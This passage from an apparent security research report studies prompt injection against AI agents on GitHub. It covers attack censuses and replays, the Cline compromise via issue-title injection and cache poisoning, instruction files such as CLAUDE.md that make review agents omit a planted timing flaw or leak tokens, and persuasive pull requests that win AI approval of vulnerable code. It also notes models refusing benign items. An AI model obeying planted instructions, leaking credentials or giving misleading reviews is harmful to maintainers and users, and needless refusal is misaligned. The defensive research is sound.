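Nakibly and Babo found no attacks in comments, but this is weak evidence that attackers avoid them, because their only data on comments came from GH Archive's small sample. The archive also lacks pull request descriptions after October 9, 2025, so the census could not include attacks in descriptions from then until the crawl began in June. No human reviewer saw any attacks that the two models overlooked.

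Security researchers, rather than criminals, probably made some of the 43 attacks. Six sent data to services that researchers commonly use to prove that an instruction ran, and several targeted projects that pay for reported flaws. Nakibly and Babo counted these as attacks because the same services can receive real secrets. That is reasonable from the project's perspective, since a successful probe looks the same as a theft.

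The census also excludes shell commands aimed at ordinary workflows that involve no AI agent, and these can arrive in much larger numbers. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes a campaign found in September 2026 by Radware, the security company where Nakibly and Babo work. Someone posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments with hidden commands to 61 repositories, most of them within 43 minutes. That is nearly twice the number of attacks on agents that the census found in 13 months. Radware found evidence in two cases that the commands ran.

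### How GitHub compares with the open web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) measured the same practice on web pages. Nakibly and Babo put the web rate at about 13 injections per million pages, close to their own 16 findings per million items on GitHub. The web figure is slightly too high because it includes injections from two targeted searches as well as from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but divides by the size of the archive alone. Common Crawl alone had 12,075 injections in 1.2 billion URLs, or about 10 per million.

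Injections on GitHub and on the web differ more in content than in frequency. Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in Common Crawl, and the most common target across all three sources was an automated scraper. Of the 15,387 injections, 13 tried to extract data, fewer than one per 90 million URLs. The 19 theft attempts found on GitHub work out to one per 7.5 million items. The two studies used different detection methods, so these rates are only roughly comparable, but a higher rate on GitHub is plausible because agents there often hold credentials worth stealing and web scrapers usually don't. Google also found few theft attempts on the web, and those were crude. However, the number of malicious injections it detected rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

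### Replaying the attacks

To estimate how many of the 43 attacks would succeed, Nakibly and Babo replayed them offline against the five models introduced in the previous section. Each model received the original post and a short description of its job, such as labelling issues or reviewing code. It could request four mock tools for running a command, reading a file, adding a label or posting a comment. The researchers ran each post twice, once as written and once without its HTML comments. They counted an attack as successful only if the model took the planted action in the first run and not in the second.

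| Model | Carried out the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the planted text | Gave no answer once HTML comments were gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna followed four of the eight attacks that tried to forge a verdict, four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets, and none of the side jobs. In one theft it contacted the attacker's server and printed environment variables. The forged verdicts may have worked more often because triage agents normally add labels, so a request for one looks less suspicious than a request for credentials. However, the numbers are too small to be sure. The result fits the web study by Khodayari and colleagues, in which small models followed planted instructions in 4.2% of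 trials and larger ones in about 1% or less.

No model carried out an attack once the HTML comments were removed. This result was nearly guaranteed, because every attack in this part of the census was inside an HTML comment and the scoring rule ignored anything a model also did without the comment. The test confirms that stripping comments removes this form of attack, but it did not cover visible instructions.

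After each of Opus's refusals, a maintainer would have had to do the work or run the agent again. In six of these cases, Opus still refused when nothing was hidden in the post, apparently because of the visible text, so it might also refuse to act on an honest report about a sensitive subject. An outsider could perhaps keep an agent from working on someone else's issue by adding suspicious text to it, though the replay didn't test that.

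Haiku had the better outcome for a busy project because it answered all but one item and often warned about the planted text. But a warning doesn't prove safety, since in six of the web study's trials a model identified the malicious instruction and then followed it.

The four models that scored zero in the replay may still be vulnerable. With one response per attack, zero successes in 43 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The researchers also judged multi-step attacks on the first step alone, and their job descriptions only approximated the prompts that the targeted projects use.

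### Hidden markers that anyone can copy

Coordinating agents through markers in comments is harmless as long as the project's own people and agents write the markers. In aidevops, a toolkit for running groups of agents, an agent claims an issue by posting a hidden marker with its name, the time and a random code. It waits eight seconds and reads the thread again, and the agent with the earliest marker gets the issue. The comment thread stores the claims, so the project needs no separate database.

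These markers are plain text in a public thread, so anyone who can comment can forge one. A forged claim could make agents ignore an issue. Forgery is more serious for the 47 markers, across ten projects, that record an approval, a bypassed check or a change's readiness to merge. If the program reading such a marker doesn't check who posted it, an outsider could post the approval themselves.

A well-trained model may not help here, because in 533 of the 1,519 orchestration findings the reader was an ordinary script that looks for a fixed pattern. An attacker would only have to copy the format exactly.

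Nakibly and Babo saw no attack that copied a marker a project uses. Microsoft's agent-framework was the only repository with both attacks and orchestration, and the forged triage note there used a format the attacker had invented. The researchers didn't check whether the programs that read the 47 markers verify the author, so the 47 are potential targets, not confirmed vulnerabilities.

The projects that use hidden markers are mostly obscure, with a median of one star, while many known attackers have targeted famous repositories. That may be why no one has copied a marker yet, but this may change. In the crawl, the number of projects coordinating agents this way rose from 11 in June 2026 to 69 in September. Almost half of the markers were in comments, where the census had the least data, so the practice is much more common than these figures show.

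## Tracing a compromise from an issue title to a published package

The compromise of Cline between December 2025 and February 2026 shows, step by step, how an issue can lead to an unauthorised release. The techniques were already public when Cline installed the triage agent that made it vulnerable.

### Aikido's warning

In December 2025, the security company Aikido reported in Daelman's *PromptPwnd* that many workflows paste an outsider's text into a prompt and give the agent credentials and tools that can change the repository. At least five Fortune 500 companies, which Daelman did not name, had such workflows. Some workflows ran only for collaborators, and others ran for anyone who filed an issue.

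Daelman's detailed example was Google's Gemini CLI repository. Its triage agent held a Gemini key, a Google Cloud access token and a repository token that could edit issues and pull requests. Google had limited the agent to four shell commands, for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. Aikido made a private copy with test credentials and filed an issue containing text disguised as an addition to the project's instruction file. The agent followed this text and wrote the Gemini key and repository token into the body of the issue, where anyone could have read them if the repository had been public.

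The workflow had passed the issue text through environment variables, which helps prevent shell injection but not prompt injection. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

Daelman also warned about the `allowed_non_write_users` setting in Anthropic's Claude Code Action. By default, the action runs only when the person who triggered it has write access to the repository. A value of `"*"` removes that check. In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could start a workflow configured this way could almost always obtain a privileged repository token. On December 21, Cline added a triage workflow with the setting at `"*"`.

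### From an issue title to a shell

Cline's workflow started Claude Opus 4.5 whenever someone opened an issue. The prompt included the issue's title word for word, and the agent's tools included a shell, file editing and web access. The job had an Anthropic key and a repository token that could read the code and write to issues. The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw later that month and published the configuration in *Clinejection* (2026).

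Khan tested the attack on a copy of the repository. The titles of the test issues imitated a tool error and told the agent to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address appeared to point to Cline's repository, but it led to a commit in a fork. According to Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), GitHub makes a fork's commits available through the original repository's address, even after the owner deletes the fork.

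Installing a package from a repository or from npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, can automatically run a script supplied by the package's author. The agent therefore ran the attacker's code without a chance to inspect it. Khan reports that the agent ran the code in every test, but doesn't give the number of tests.

The instructions were visible in the title, and installing a missing tool is an ordinary troubleshooting step. Newer Claude models resisted all the planted instructions in the replay described in the previous section, but in a workflow like Cline's, a single mistake by the model can let a stranger run any program on the runner.

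At this point the attacker could steal the Anthropic key and edit issues. The publishing credentials were in a different workflow, which ran on a different temporary machine. To reach them, the attacker needed something that both workflows used.

### From the triage job to the release job

Both jobs could use the repository's build cache, which stores files such as a program's dependencies so that jobs don't have to download or build them again. A job saves files under a name called a key, and a later job can restore them using the same key. GitHub's *Dependency caching reference* explains that workflow runs on the same branch can share these files. Cline's triage workflow did not use caching, but it and the nightly release workflow both ran on the project's default branch. Any program on the triage runner could therefore save files that the release job would later restore.

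Limiting the triage job's repository token did not prevent this, because a runner writes to the cache with a separate credential, the Actions runtime token. *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* (2026) describes how Khan had already exploited this on a live Google project. A test workflow in one of the Angular web framework's repositories had a read-only repository token and no secrets, so code running in it seemed harmless. Khan used it to plant files in the cache, and the next day a scheduled job restored them and leaked the access token of the Angular team's bot. Google paid Khan a $31,337 reward.

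The attacker could not directly replace the release job's cache entries, because a job cannot overwrite an existing entry and Cline's triage token lacked the permission to delete one. But GitHub deletes entries itself when a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB, starting with the least recently used. An attacker can fill the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the release job's entries, then save malicious files under the same keys.

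The keys were easy to predict because Cline formed them from the runner's operating system and a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the project's lock file, which anyone could read in the repository. A matching key meant that the list of dependencies had not changed, but it did not verify the files saved under that key.

GitHub had recently made this step faster. It used to delete excess entries about once a day, so an attacker had to fill the cache, wait for the deletion, and take over a job a second time to plant the files. Each extra attempt increased the chance that a maintainer would notice. GitHub's *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (2025) announced hourly checks from November. Khan says deletion became immediate on November 20, when GitHub began selling cache space beyond the free 10 GB (GitHub, 2025).

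The difference between hourly and immediate deletion matters little here because a job on GitHub's own runners can last several hours. Under either schedule, an attacker could fill the cache, wait for the deletion and plant the files in a single run. Paying for a larger cache would only require the attacker to write more junk.

Cline's release job ran at about 2 a.m. UTC. If it restored planted files, the attacker's code would run in that job with access to three credentials, one each for publishing to npm, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. The last two are the stores that distribute Cline's editor extension.

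### Why the nightly credentials could publish production releases

Many projects publish a nightly build for people who want to test the latest changes, and a stable release for everyone else. Cline had separate workflows for the two, but the nightly credentials could also publish stable releases. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX issue tokens per publisher rather than per extension, and Cline used the same publisher for both versions. npm can restrict a token to one package, but Cline published its nightly and stable command-line tools as versions of the same package.

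The stable release workflow was better protected because it did not restore files from the cache and required a maintainer's approval. In its first reply to Khan, Cline said this approval had helped reduce the exposure. But anyone with a publishing token can upload a package from their own computer, without running the workflow or getting approval.

### From the first report to the unauthorised release

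| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds the triage workflow |
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private reporting system and by email |
| January 8 to February 7 | Khan tries three more times and receives only a ticket number |
| January 28 | An unknown account opens an issue with planted instructions in its title |
| January 31 to February 3 | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
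| February 9 | Khan publishes the flaw, and Cline removes the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes |
| February 10 | An anonymous person tells Khan that they have npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline that still work, and Khan forwards the message to Cline |
| February 11 | Cline says it has replaced all its publishing credentials |
| February 17, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone uses an old npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool |
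| February 17, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| February 17, 11:30 a.m. | Cline marks version 2.3.0 as deprecated, about eight hours after its release |

According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the exposed npm token still worked because Cline had deleted the wrong token while replacing its credentials. Cline then checked npm's token page for the organisation, which omitted the exposed token and listed no active ones. npm's record for version 2.3.0 names a Cline user account as the publisher, so the token may have belonged to that account. That could explain why the organisation's page omitted it.

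Cline's assurance on February 11 also relied on an audit of every release since December 21, including 41 npm versions. The audit correctly found no unauthorised releases, but it could not show whether someone had a working token they had not yet used.

### What is known about the attacker

Michael Bargury, another security researcher, reconstructed the January attack in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). On January 28, an account whose name imitated GitHub's automation forked Cline's repository. Twelve minutes later it opened an issue with a title closely modelled on Khan's tests, and about five minutes after that it closed the issue and retitled it "user error". The issue has since been deleted, but Bargury recovered it from GH Archive.

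The attacker probably learned the technique from Khan's test repository, which was public and had contained the test issues since January 2. Khan's article can't have been the source, because it appeared 12 days after the attack.

The unusual failures in the nightly release began three days later. The cleanup step after fetching the code failed without producing any output, which is a known sign of Cacheract, Khan's public tool for demonstrating cache poisoning. Khan concluded that someone appeared to have planted files in Cline's cache.

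The evidence that someone tried the attack is strong, and the failures suggest that it got as far as the release job. Nobody has publicly confirmed how the person who published version 2.3.0 got the token. Khan reproduced the prompt injection only on a copy of the repository, and called the triage agent the most obvious route into the cache but left open whether the attacker had used it. The attacker deleted the scripts that the planted issue led to, and Bargury could not recover them. Cline describes the route through the cache as one an attacker could have taken.

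Bargury is highly confident that the account from January also stole the token and published the package. That is the simplest explanation, but the evidence connecting the account to the February release is circumstantial. If someone stole the token through the triage agent, they did so before February 9, when Cline removed the workflow. Snyk therefore confuses the theft with the later use of the token when it says that someone exploited the flaw eight days after Khan published it.

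The day before, the account had attacked a New Relic test repository, using a branch name that the repository's workflow would run as a command. Bargury thinks the account's owner was a bug hunter, someone who looks for security flaws in return for rewards. The harmless payload is consistent with this, but publishing an altered package goes well beyond testing for a flaw.

### How serious the release was

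Version 2.3.0 differed from 2.2.3 only by one added instruction, which caused npm to install OpenClaw on the user's machine. OpenClaw is a legitimate open source agent that can run commands and read files. The release did not affect Cline's editor extensions.

Cline's security advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rated the severity as low. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, agreed that the impact was low, compared the attack to a prank and saw no need for users to replace their credentials. However, Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, advised users to replace any credentials accessible on the machine.

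Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, considered OpenClaw a dangerous payload. It can run a permanent background service with access to the user's keys, and earlier versions had a critical flaw that could give an attacker control of that service. But Plate found that Cline version 2.3.0 did not install or start the service. The added instruction requested the latest version of OpenClaw, which should have included the fix. The direct harm to users was therefore probably small.

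Bargury objected to the low rating because a stolen publishing token is about as serious as a compromise can be. Whoever had it could have put any code into the package. With the editor extension's credentials, an attacker could have pushed a malicious update to more than five million installations, many of which update automatically. The low rating fairly describes the package, but a project with a similar workflow should judge its risk by what an attacker could do with the stolen credentials.

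### Where the figure of 4,000 machines came from

Likhith's company, StepSecurity, reported that users had downloaded version 2.3.0 about 4,000 times. In some accounts, this figure became the number of developer machines compromised. The headline of a March 2026 article by grith.ai referred to machines, although the article's text, as quoted by LWN (2026), referred to downloads.

The 4,000 downloads in eight hours are not a count of the people affected. npm counts every fetch of the package, including those by test servers and security scanners, and repeated installations on one machine. The total is also close to Cline's normal traffic. Plate counted 418,545 downloads in the 30 days up to February 17, which is about 4,650 for every eight hours (418,545 ÷ 90).

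The installation reached some machines. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft saw a small but noticeable rise in OpenClaw installations that day. No reliable count of affected machines is available.

### Where each measure would have broken the chain

| Step in the attack | Measure that would have stopped it | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger starts the agent | Keep the default setting that requires write access | A maintainer may still ask an agent to read the stranger's issue |
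| The agent runs a command | Remove the shell and file-writing tools | The agent may leak credentials through issue edits, as in Gemini CLI |
| The package runs a script during installation | Use npm 12, which by default blocks install scripts and packages from repository addresses | An agent with a shell can run other harmful commands |
| The triage job writes to the shared cache | Give jobs that outsiders can start read-only access to the cache | The attacker can still steal the triage job's own secrets |
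| The release job restores planted files | Don't use a cache in jobs that have publishing credentials | Other inputs to the release job may still be unsafe |
| The nightly credentials publish a stable release | Use a separate package and publisher for nightly builds | Users of nightly builds are still exposed |
| The attacker publishes from another computer | Disable publishing with long-lived tokens | Code running in the release job may still be able to publish |
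| Users install the new version | Wait a few days before adopting new releases | People who install it by hand are still exposed |

Two of these measures are now GitHub defaults. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced in June that a job can no longer write to the cache if it runs in the context of the default branch and someone without write access can trigger its event. A workflow that starts when anyone opens an issue meets both conditions, so an attacker could no longer use the cache to get from Cline's triage job to its release job. In July, GitHub's dependency updater Dependabot began waiting at least three days before proposing an ordinary update, much longer than the eight hours Cline's unauthorised release was available.

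The npm 12 defaults could have interrupted the attack in two places. The triage agent ran the attacker's code by installing a package from a repository address, and version 2.3.0 used an install script to add OpenClaw. But restricting installs from repository addresses would not make an agent with a shell safe, because an attacker could ask it to run a different command.

Cline had already partly adopted trusted publishing, in which npm gives a short-lived credential to a specific workflow so that the project doesn't need to store a permanent token. The advisory lists trusted publishing among the changes made after the incident, but Plate and Likhith found from npm's records that Cline had been using it before version 2.3.0. According to Plate, Cline had apparently not disabled publishing with the older tokens, so the stolen one still worked.

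Trusted publishing doesn't help if the release job runs malicious code. In another attack in 2026, a fork's workflow planted files in a cache that a release job later restored. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* notes that the published package had a valid provenance record, a signed statement of where and how it was built. The statement was accurate, but the build was compromised. A project that uses trusted publishing should therefore keep shared caches out of its release job. It can also use npm's staged publishing, introduced in May 2026, which holds each new version until a person approves it with two-factor authentication.

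### Lessons for incident response

Cline took 39 days to act on Khan's report, then removed the vulnerable workflows within half an hour of the public disclosure. Google had disabled the vulnerable Angular workflow the day after Khan reported it. If Cline had acted before January 28, no agent would have read the planted issue. A project that can't investigate a report immediately can switch off the agent and have maintainers sort issues by hand until it can. Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping their test repositories private, since someone seems to have copied Khan's technique from a public one.

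Removing the workflow does not remove files already planted in the cache. GitHub deletes entries that no job has used for seven days, but a nightly job would use a malicious entry often enough to keep it from expiring. Cline solved this by removing caching from its publishing workflows. A project that keeps caching should delete every cache entry before running another release.

After replacing a credential, the project should test that the old one no longer works. A list of active tokens isn't enough, as Cline discovered. The project can try the old token on a harmless request, such as looking up the account it belongs to, and confirm that the registry rejects it. It should do this before overwriting the stored secret, because GitHub won't display that secret again. It should also test every other credential that the compromised jobs could have exposed. Cline had a second chance to find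 its mistake on February 10, when it received the anonymous warning that its credentials were still valid.

Monitoring releases can limit the damage if a token is missed. StepSecurity's system flagged version 2.3.0 within 14 minutes because it was published from a user account instead of through the usual workflow and had no provenance record. The attack came in the middle of the night in California, and Cline released the clean version almost eight hours later. Maintainers can set up an alert for any release published outside their normal workflow and decide in advance who will respond at night.

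Before cleaning up, someone should save the issue's text and edit history, the workflow logs, and a list of the cache entries as evidence. trackr.live's *GitHub Logs the Workflow Run, Not the Cache Write* warns that saving a file to the cache leaves almost no trace in the usual logs. Bargury could recover the deleted Cline issue only because GH Archive had a copy.

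## Testing an AI reviewer against pull requests that carry instructions

Cline's attacker had only an issue title to work with. A pull request gives an outsider more control because it can add files to a review agent's working copy of the repository, including the agent's own instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` or `GEMINI.md`. This is called configuration-file injection. In live tests by Isbarov and colleagues, seven of nine models obeyed such a file, including four that had refused every instruction to steal or to write a false review when it was planted in a description or issue.

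### How an outsider's file becomes project guidance

Suppose the calendar library now has an agent that reviews pull requests. A stranger submits code and a new instruction file in the repository's top folder.

1. The workflow starts, and its checkout step copies a trial merge of the stranger's branch onto the runner. The stranger's instruction file is now where the project's own file would be.
2. The agent's software looks for instruction files before it reads the pull request. Google's Gemini CLI loads `GEMINI.md` as trusted project memory, OpenAI's Codex searches the folders for `AGENTS.md`, and Anthropic's action directs the model to always read and follow `CLAUDE.md`.
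3. The agent reviews the change with the stranger's rules already in force.

Isbarov and colleagues argue that the model can't tell such a file from one the owner wrote. This is slightly overstated, because the list of changes also shows the file as newly added, and two models did resist. But the software gives the model no warning. The poisoned rule files described earlier needed a developer to adopt them, whereas here nobody on the project has accepted anything.

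### What the ordinary trigger still protects

The ordinary trigger only partly protects a review agent. It keeps secrets from a stranger's code, but an attacker can cause a misleading review without stealing a secret, and the job has a repository token under either trigger. Of the attacks that Isbarov and colleagues ran through instruction files, only the theft of a Gemini key required the privileged trigger.

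The paper doesn't mention that the ordinary trigger also withholds the agent's model key from fork pull requests. The Claude and Codex workflows in the tests used that trigger, and the paper doesn't explain how they got a key. Those results apply most directly to projects that have found some way to run the agent on outside contributions.

The privileged trigger gives the workflow the key, but the stranger's instruction file reaches the runner only if the workflow also fetches the stranger's branch, as the calendar library's workflow did in the first section. GitHub's standard checkout step now blocks this, though a workflow can still fetch the branch with its own commands. To judge a workflow, a maintainer needs to know whether the agent has a working key on pull requests from forks, and whose instruction file is on the runner when the agent starts.

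### Live tests on temporary repositories

For each run, the researchers' framework, GitInject, created a new public repository and installed a real workflow with real credentials. It then opened the malicious pull request or issue, waited for the workflow to finish, checked the result and deleted the repository. The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows from four providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline), with five runs each.

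The framework detected theft by searching GitHub for the stolen data. A misleading review leaves no such trace, so a language model judged whether the review had missed the planted flaw, and the researchers checked every reported verdict by hand.

Not every attack applied to every workflow. Of the 23 combinations they tried, 15 succeeded against at least one model. The table counts successful attacks by model and by where the attacker put the instructions.

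| Model | Description or issue | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

GPT-4o mini was the only model that leaked a token because of a pull request description. The checkout step had left a copy of the repository token in the Git settings on the runner, and the agent posted it in a public comment. Google's workflow turns off this storage, so the Git settings would have contained no token to leak.

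The table leaves out the Cline workflow and an attack on the project's budget. In the Cline workflow, GPT-4o mini read an issue disguised as a routine diagnostic request and published a list of the owner's private repositories. The budget attack used a pull request description at GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters to make the agent process and write as much as possible. It worked against Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which had refused the other instructions in descriptions. A successful run cost the owner $1.11 in model charges, and a refusal still cost $0.32. The attacker pays nothing, and a hundred such pull requests would cost the owner at most about $111, a nuisance for most projects.

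### Isolating the file as the cause

An attack in an instruction file might succeed only because it is better written than one in the pull request description. To rule this out, Isbarov and colleagues put the same instructions in both places, with the same model and workflow. They made 14 comparisons, using two attacks on each of the seven models that had obeyed the file. In ten, the attack worked only through the file. In the other four, which were both attacks on GPT-4o mini and the misleading review on the two Gemini Flash models, it worked both ways.

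The clearest case is the Gemini key, which Google's software hides from the commands the agent runs. An attacker therefore has to get the agent to recover the key from the program that started those commands. All three Gemini models refused to do this in all five runs when the instruction was in the description, but did it in all five when the same instruction was in `GEMINI.md`.

The wording of the attacks made little difference. The researchers had another model write ten new versions of each of two attacks, changing the phrasing, the order and the surrounding text, and ran each version once against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every version worked in the instruction file and none worked in the description.

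They then tried the same two attacks on GitLab, which is a rival code host, and on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Each figure is the number of successes in five runs with Claude Code.

| Attack and location | GitHub | GitLab | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading review, instruction file | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Misleading review, description | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Token theft, instruction file | 5 | 5 | 5 |
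| Token theft, description | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The file worked on every platform tested, so the weakness isn't limited to GitHub. On Hugging Face, the pull request description was also dangerous, perhaps because the agent there gives it as much authority as project guidance, though the researchers didn't confirm this. They wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so the results don't cover GitLab's own AI product.

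### A review that leaves out a flaw

The attack on the reviewer's judgment used a pull request that added a security module to a web application. The module protected against forged requests by checking a secret token sent with each form. It compared the submitted token with the correct one using an ordinary equality test, which can stop at the first character that differs. The time the check takes can then reveal how much of a guess was right, which lets an attacker work out the token piece by piece. Safe code uses a comparison that takes the same time whatever the input, and a comment in the module falsely described the equality test as one.

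The pull request also added a `CLAUDE.md` file with a section on review scope. According to this section, a separate security team checked comparisons in security code, so the reviewer should not report them.

Claude's review described the token comparison as properly handled and raised only points unrelated to security. When the researchers ran the same review without the added file, Claude reported the timing flaw, so the file had caused the omission.

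This is judgment manipulation. The instruction looks much like one a real project might write, since large organisations do divide reviews between teams. A maintainer who reads only the agent's comment sees a competent review with a few minor suggestions, and no credentials have moved for a monitoring tool to detect. The visible clue is the added instruction file, so a person should read any change an outside contributor makes to such a file before trusting the agent's verdict on the rest of the pull request.

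### Persuading a reviewer without giving it instructions

An outsider can also mislead a reviewer by arguing well. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, using 33 known vulnerabilities from 20 open source projects. For each one, they prepared a pull request that undid the original security fix. They submitted these to isolated copies of the projects' review systems, which used either Claude Code or CodeRabbit, a commercial review service.

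With a neutral description, the reviewers rejected 29 of the 33 changes. Stock phrases, such as a claim that security experts had written the code, made almost no difference in 264 tests and sometimes aroused suspicion. One review noted that real security engineers wouldn't need to state their credentials in code comments.

The researchers then had a language model write a detailed case for each change. If the reviewer rejected the change, the model read the objections and revised the text, for up to ten rounds. This got 32 of the 33 changes approved. The reviewer had already approved four of those with the neutral description, so persuasion reversed 28 of the 29 initial rejections. All 17 attacks on Claude Code succeeded within four rounds of revision, at an average cost of less than $2 a round.

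For Strapi, a content management system, the successful text included an invented mathematical proof that users could not bypass the access rules. The reviewer rated the change 10 out of 10 for security. In another case, a simpler trick worked on CodeRabbit. It searched the code for a function that makes text safe to display, and the attacker had put the function's name in a comment, where it had no effect.

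The approvals were fairly stable. When the researchers reran each approving review five times, Claude Code approved the change again in 76% of its reruns and CodeRabbit in 66%. An attacker needs only one approval, and can practise in private beforehand because an open source project's review prompt is usually public.

Removing the pull request description before the review restored the correct verdict in 16 of the 32 cases. Removing the commit message and code comments as well restored it in another 12, and the remaining four were the changes that had passed without any persuasive text. A project could therefore run a separate security review on the code without any of this text. That review would also lack honest contributors' explanations, and the study didn't measure how many good changes it would wrongly reject.

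These reviewers used Claude models from the 4.5 generation, and the attacker knew which system to practise on. No human reviewers took part. The experiment still shows a limit of prompt injection filters, because the winning texts contained arguments about the code and no command for a filter to catch.

### Why simulated tests misjudge this setting

Most tests of prompt injection use simulated tools, so when the model asks to run a command, the test program returns a prepared answer. Isbarov and colleagues compared three such benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, with live runs of the same 69 combinations of attack, model and task. Of the 69 live runs, 14 succeeded and 55 failed.

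| Benchmark | Real attacks missed | False alarms | Agreement with live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 8 of 55 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

The two benchmarks that detected nothing matched the actual outcomes most often, because they predicted that every attack would fail and most did. A maintainer or vendor who saw only the agreement figure would choose the wrong tool.

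In a live run, the checkout step had stored a token, and an agent that obeyed the pull request's instructions could find it with a command. The benchmark missed these attacks because its simulated runner contained no stored token, so the same command returned nothing and the attack was scored as a failure. The false alarms occurred because the simulators didn't reproduce the sandbox and network rules that stopped some thefts on GitHub.

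The 71.4% comes from tasks the researchers chose to expose this gap, so it isn't AgentDojo's general error rate. Six of the ten tasks depended on things that exist only on a real runner, which none of the three benchmarks was built to imitate. The earlier replay of 43 real attacks also used mock tools, but it recorded what each model tried to do, which can be observed in a simulation.

Live tests can mislead too if the tester uses the wrong account. In one attack, a failing test printed a message that led a repair agent to move a release tag to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. The agent never started when the attack came from an outsider's fork, because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow checks first. A maintainer who tests an agent should therefore submit the test from an account with no connection to the project.

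### How little five runs prove

An attack that fails in all five test runs may still work fairly often. For zero successes in *n* runs, the 95% Wilson interval has an upper limit of about 3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84), which is 43.4% for five runs. Similarly, five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 56.6%. A tester would need 73 failures in a row to bring the upper limit down to 5%.

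The results are more reliable together than individually. An attack with a 40% success rate would fail five times in a row only about 8% of the time, so if many of the attacks had middling rates, some tests would have produced both successes and failures. None of the tests on GitHub did, so the contrast between the file and the description is probably real. However, a score of zero for a particular model is weak evidence that the model is safe.

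More runs of the same text wouldn't settle that either, because a real attacker whose first attempt fails will write something else.

### Whether stronger models solve the problem

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were the newest models from their companies in the tests, and both resisted the instructions in the file and in the description. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model tested, followed the instructions in the file in both attacks. Two file attacks per model are too few to show a trend.

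GPT-5.4's clean record also didn't carry over to other work. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), it followed 58% to 59% of indirect attacks, depending on the software around it. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 9.5% to 12.5%. The attacks included attempts to sabotage legal filings and redirect confidential email. These tasks aren't code reviews, so the results don't indicate how either model would treat a pull request, but they show that resistance in one setting doesn't reliably predict resistance in another.

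A public competition gives a better idea of what determined people can do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on one in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, they had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, keep its final answer from revealing it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, 2.5% of attempts succeeded in the coding scenarios, some of which imitated pull request reviews.

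Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Neither model followed the instructions to steal or to give false reviews that Isbarov and colleagues planted in descriptions and issues, but in the competition 1.0% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet and 1.3% against Haiku. The two results are compatible, since five runs of a few fixed texts would usually produce no successes at rates that low.

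Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause. That is fair for a single attempt by a less informed attacker but misleading for someone who keeps trying. Even Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a separate benchmark by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. A single strong attack succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, that last figure would be more than 99%, so some scenarios evidently hold up under repeated attack much better than others.

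Attacks that beat a strong model also tend to work on weaker ones. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models in 44% to 81% of cases. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. An attacker who doesn't know which model a project uses can therefore practise on the strongest one available.

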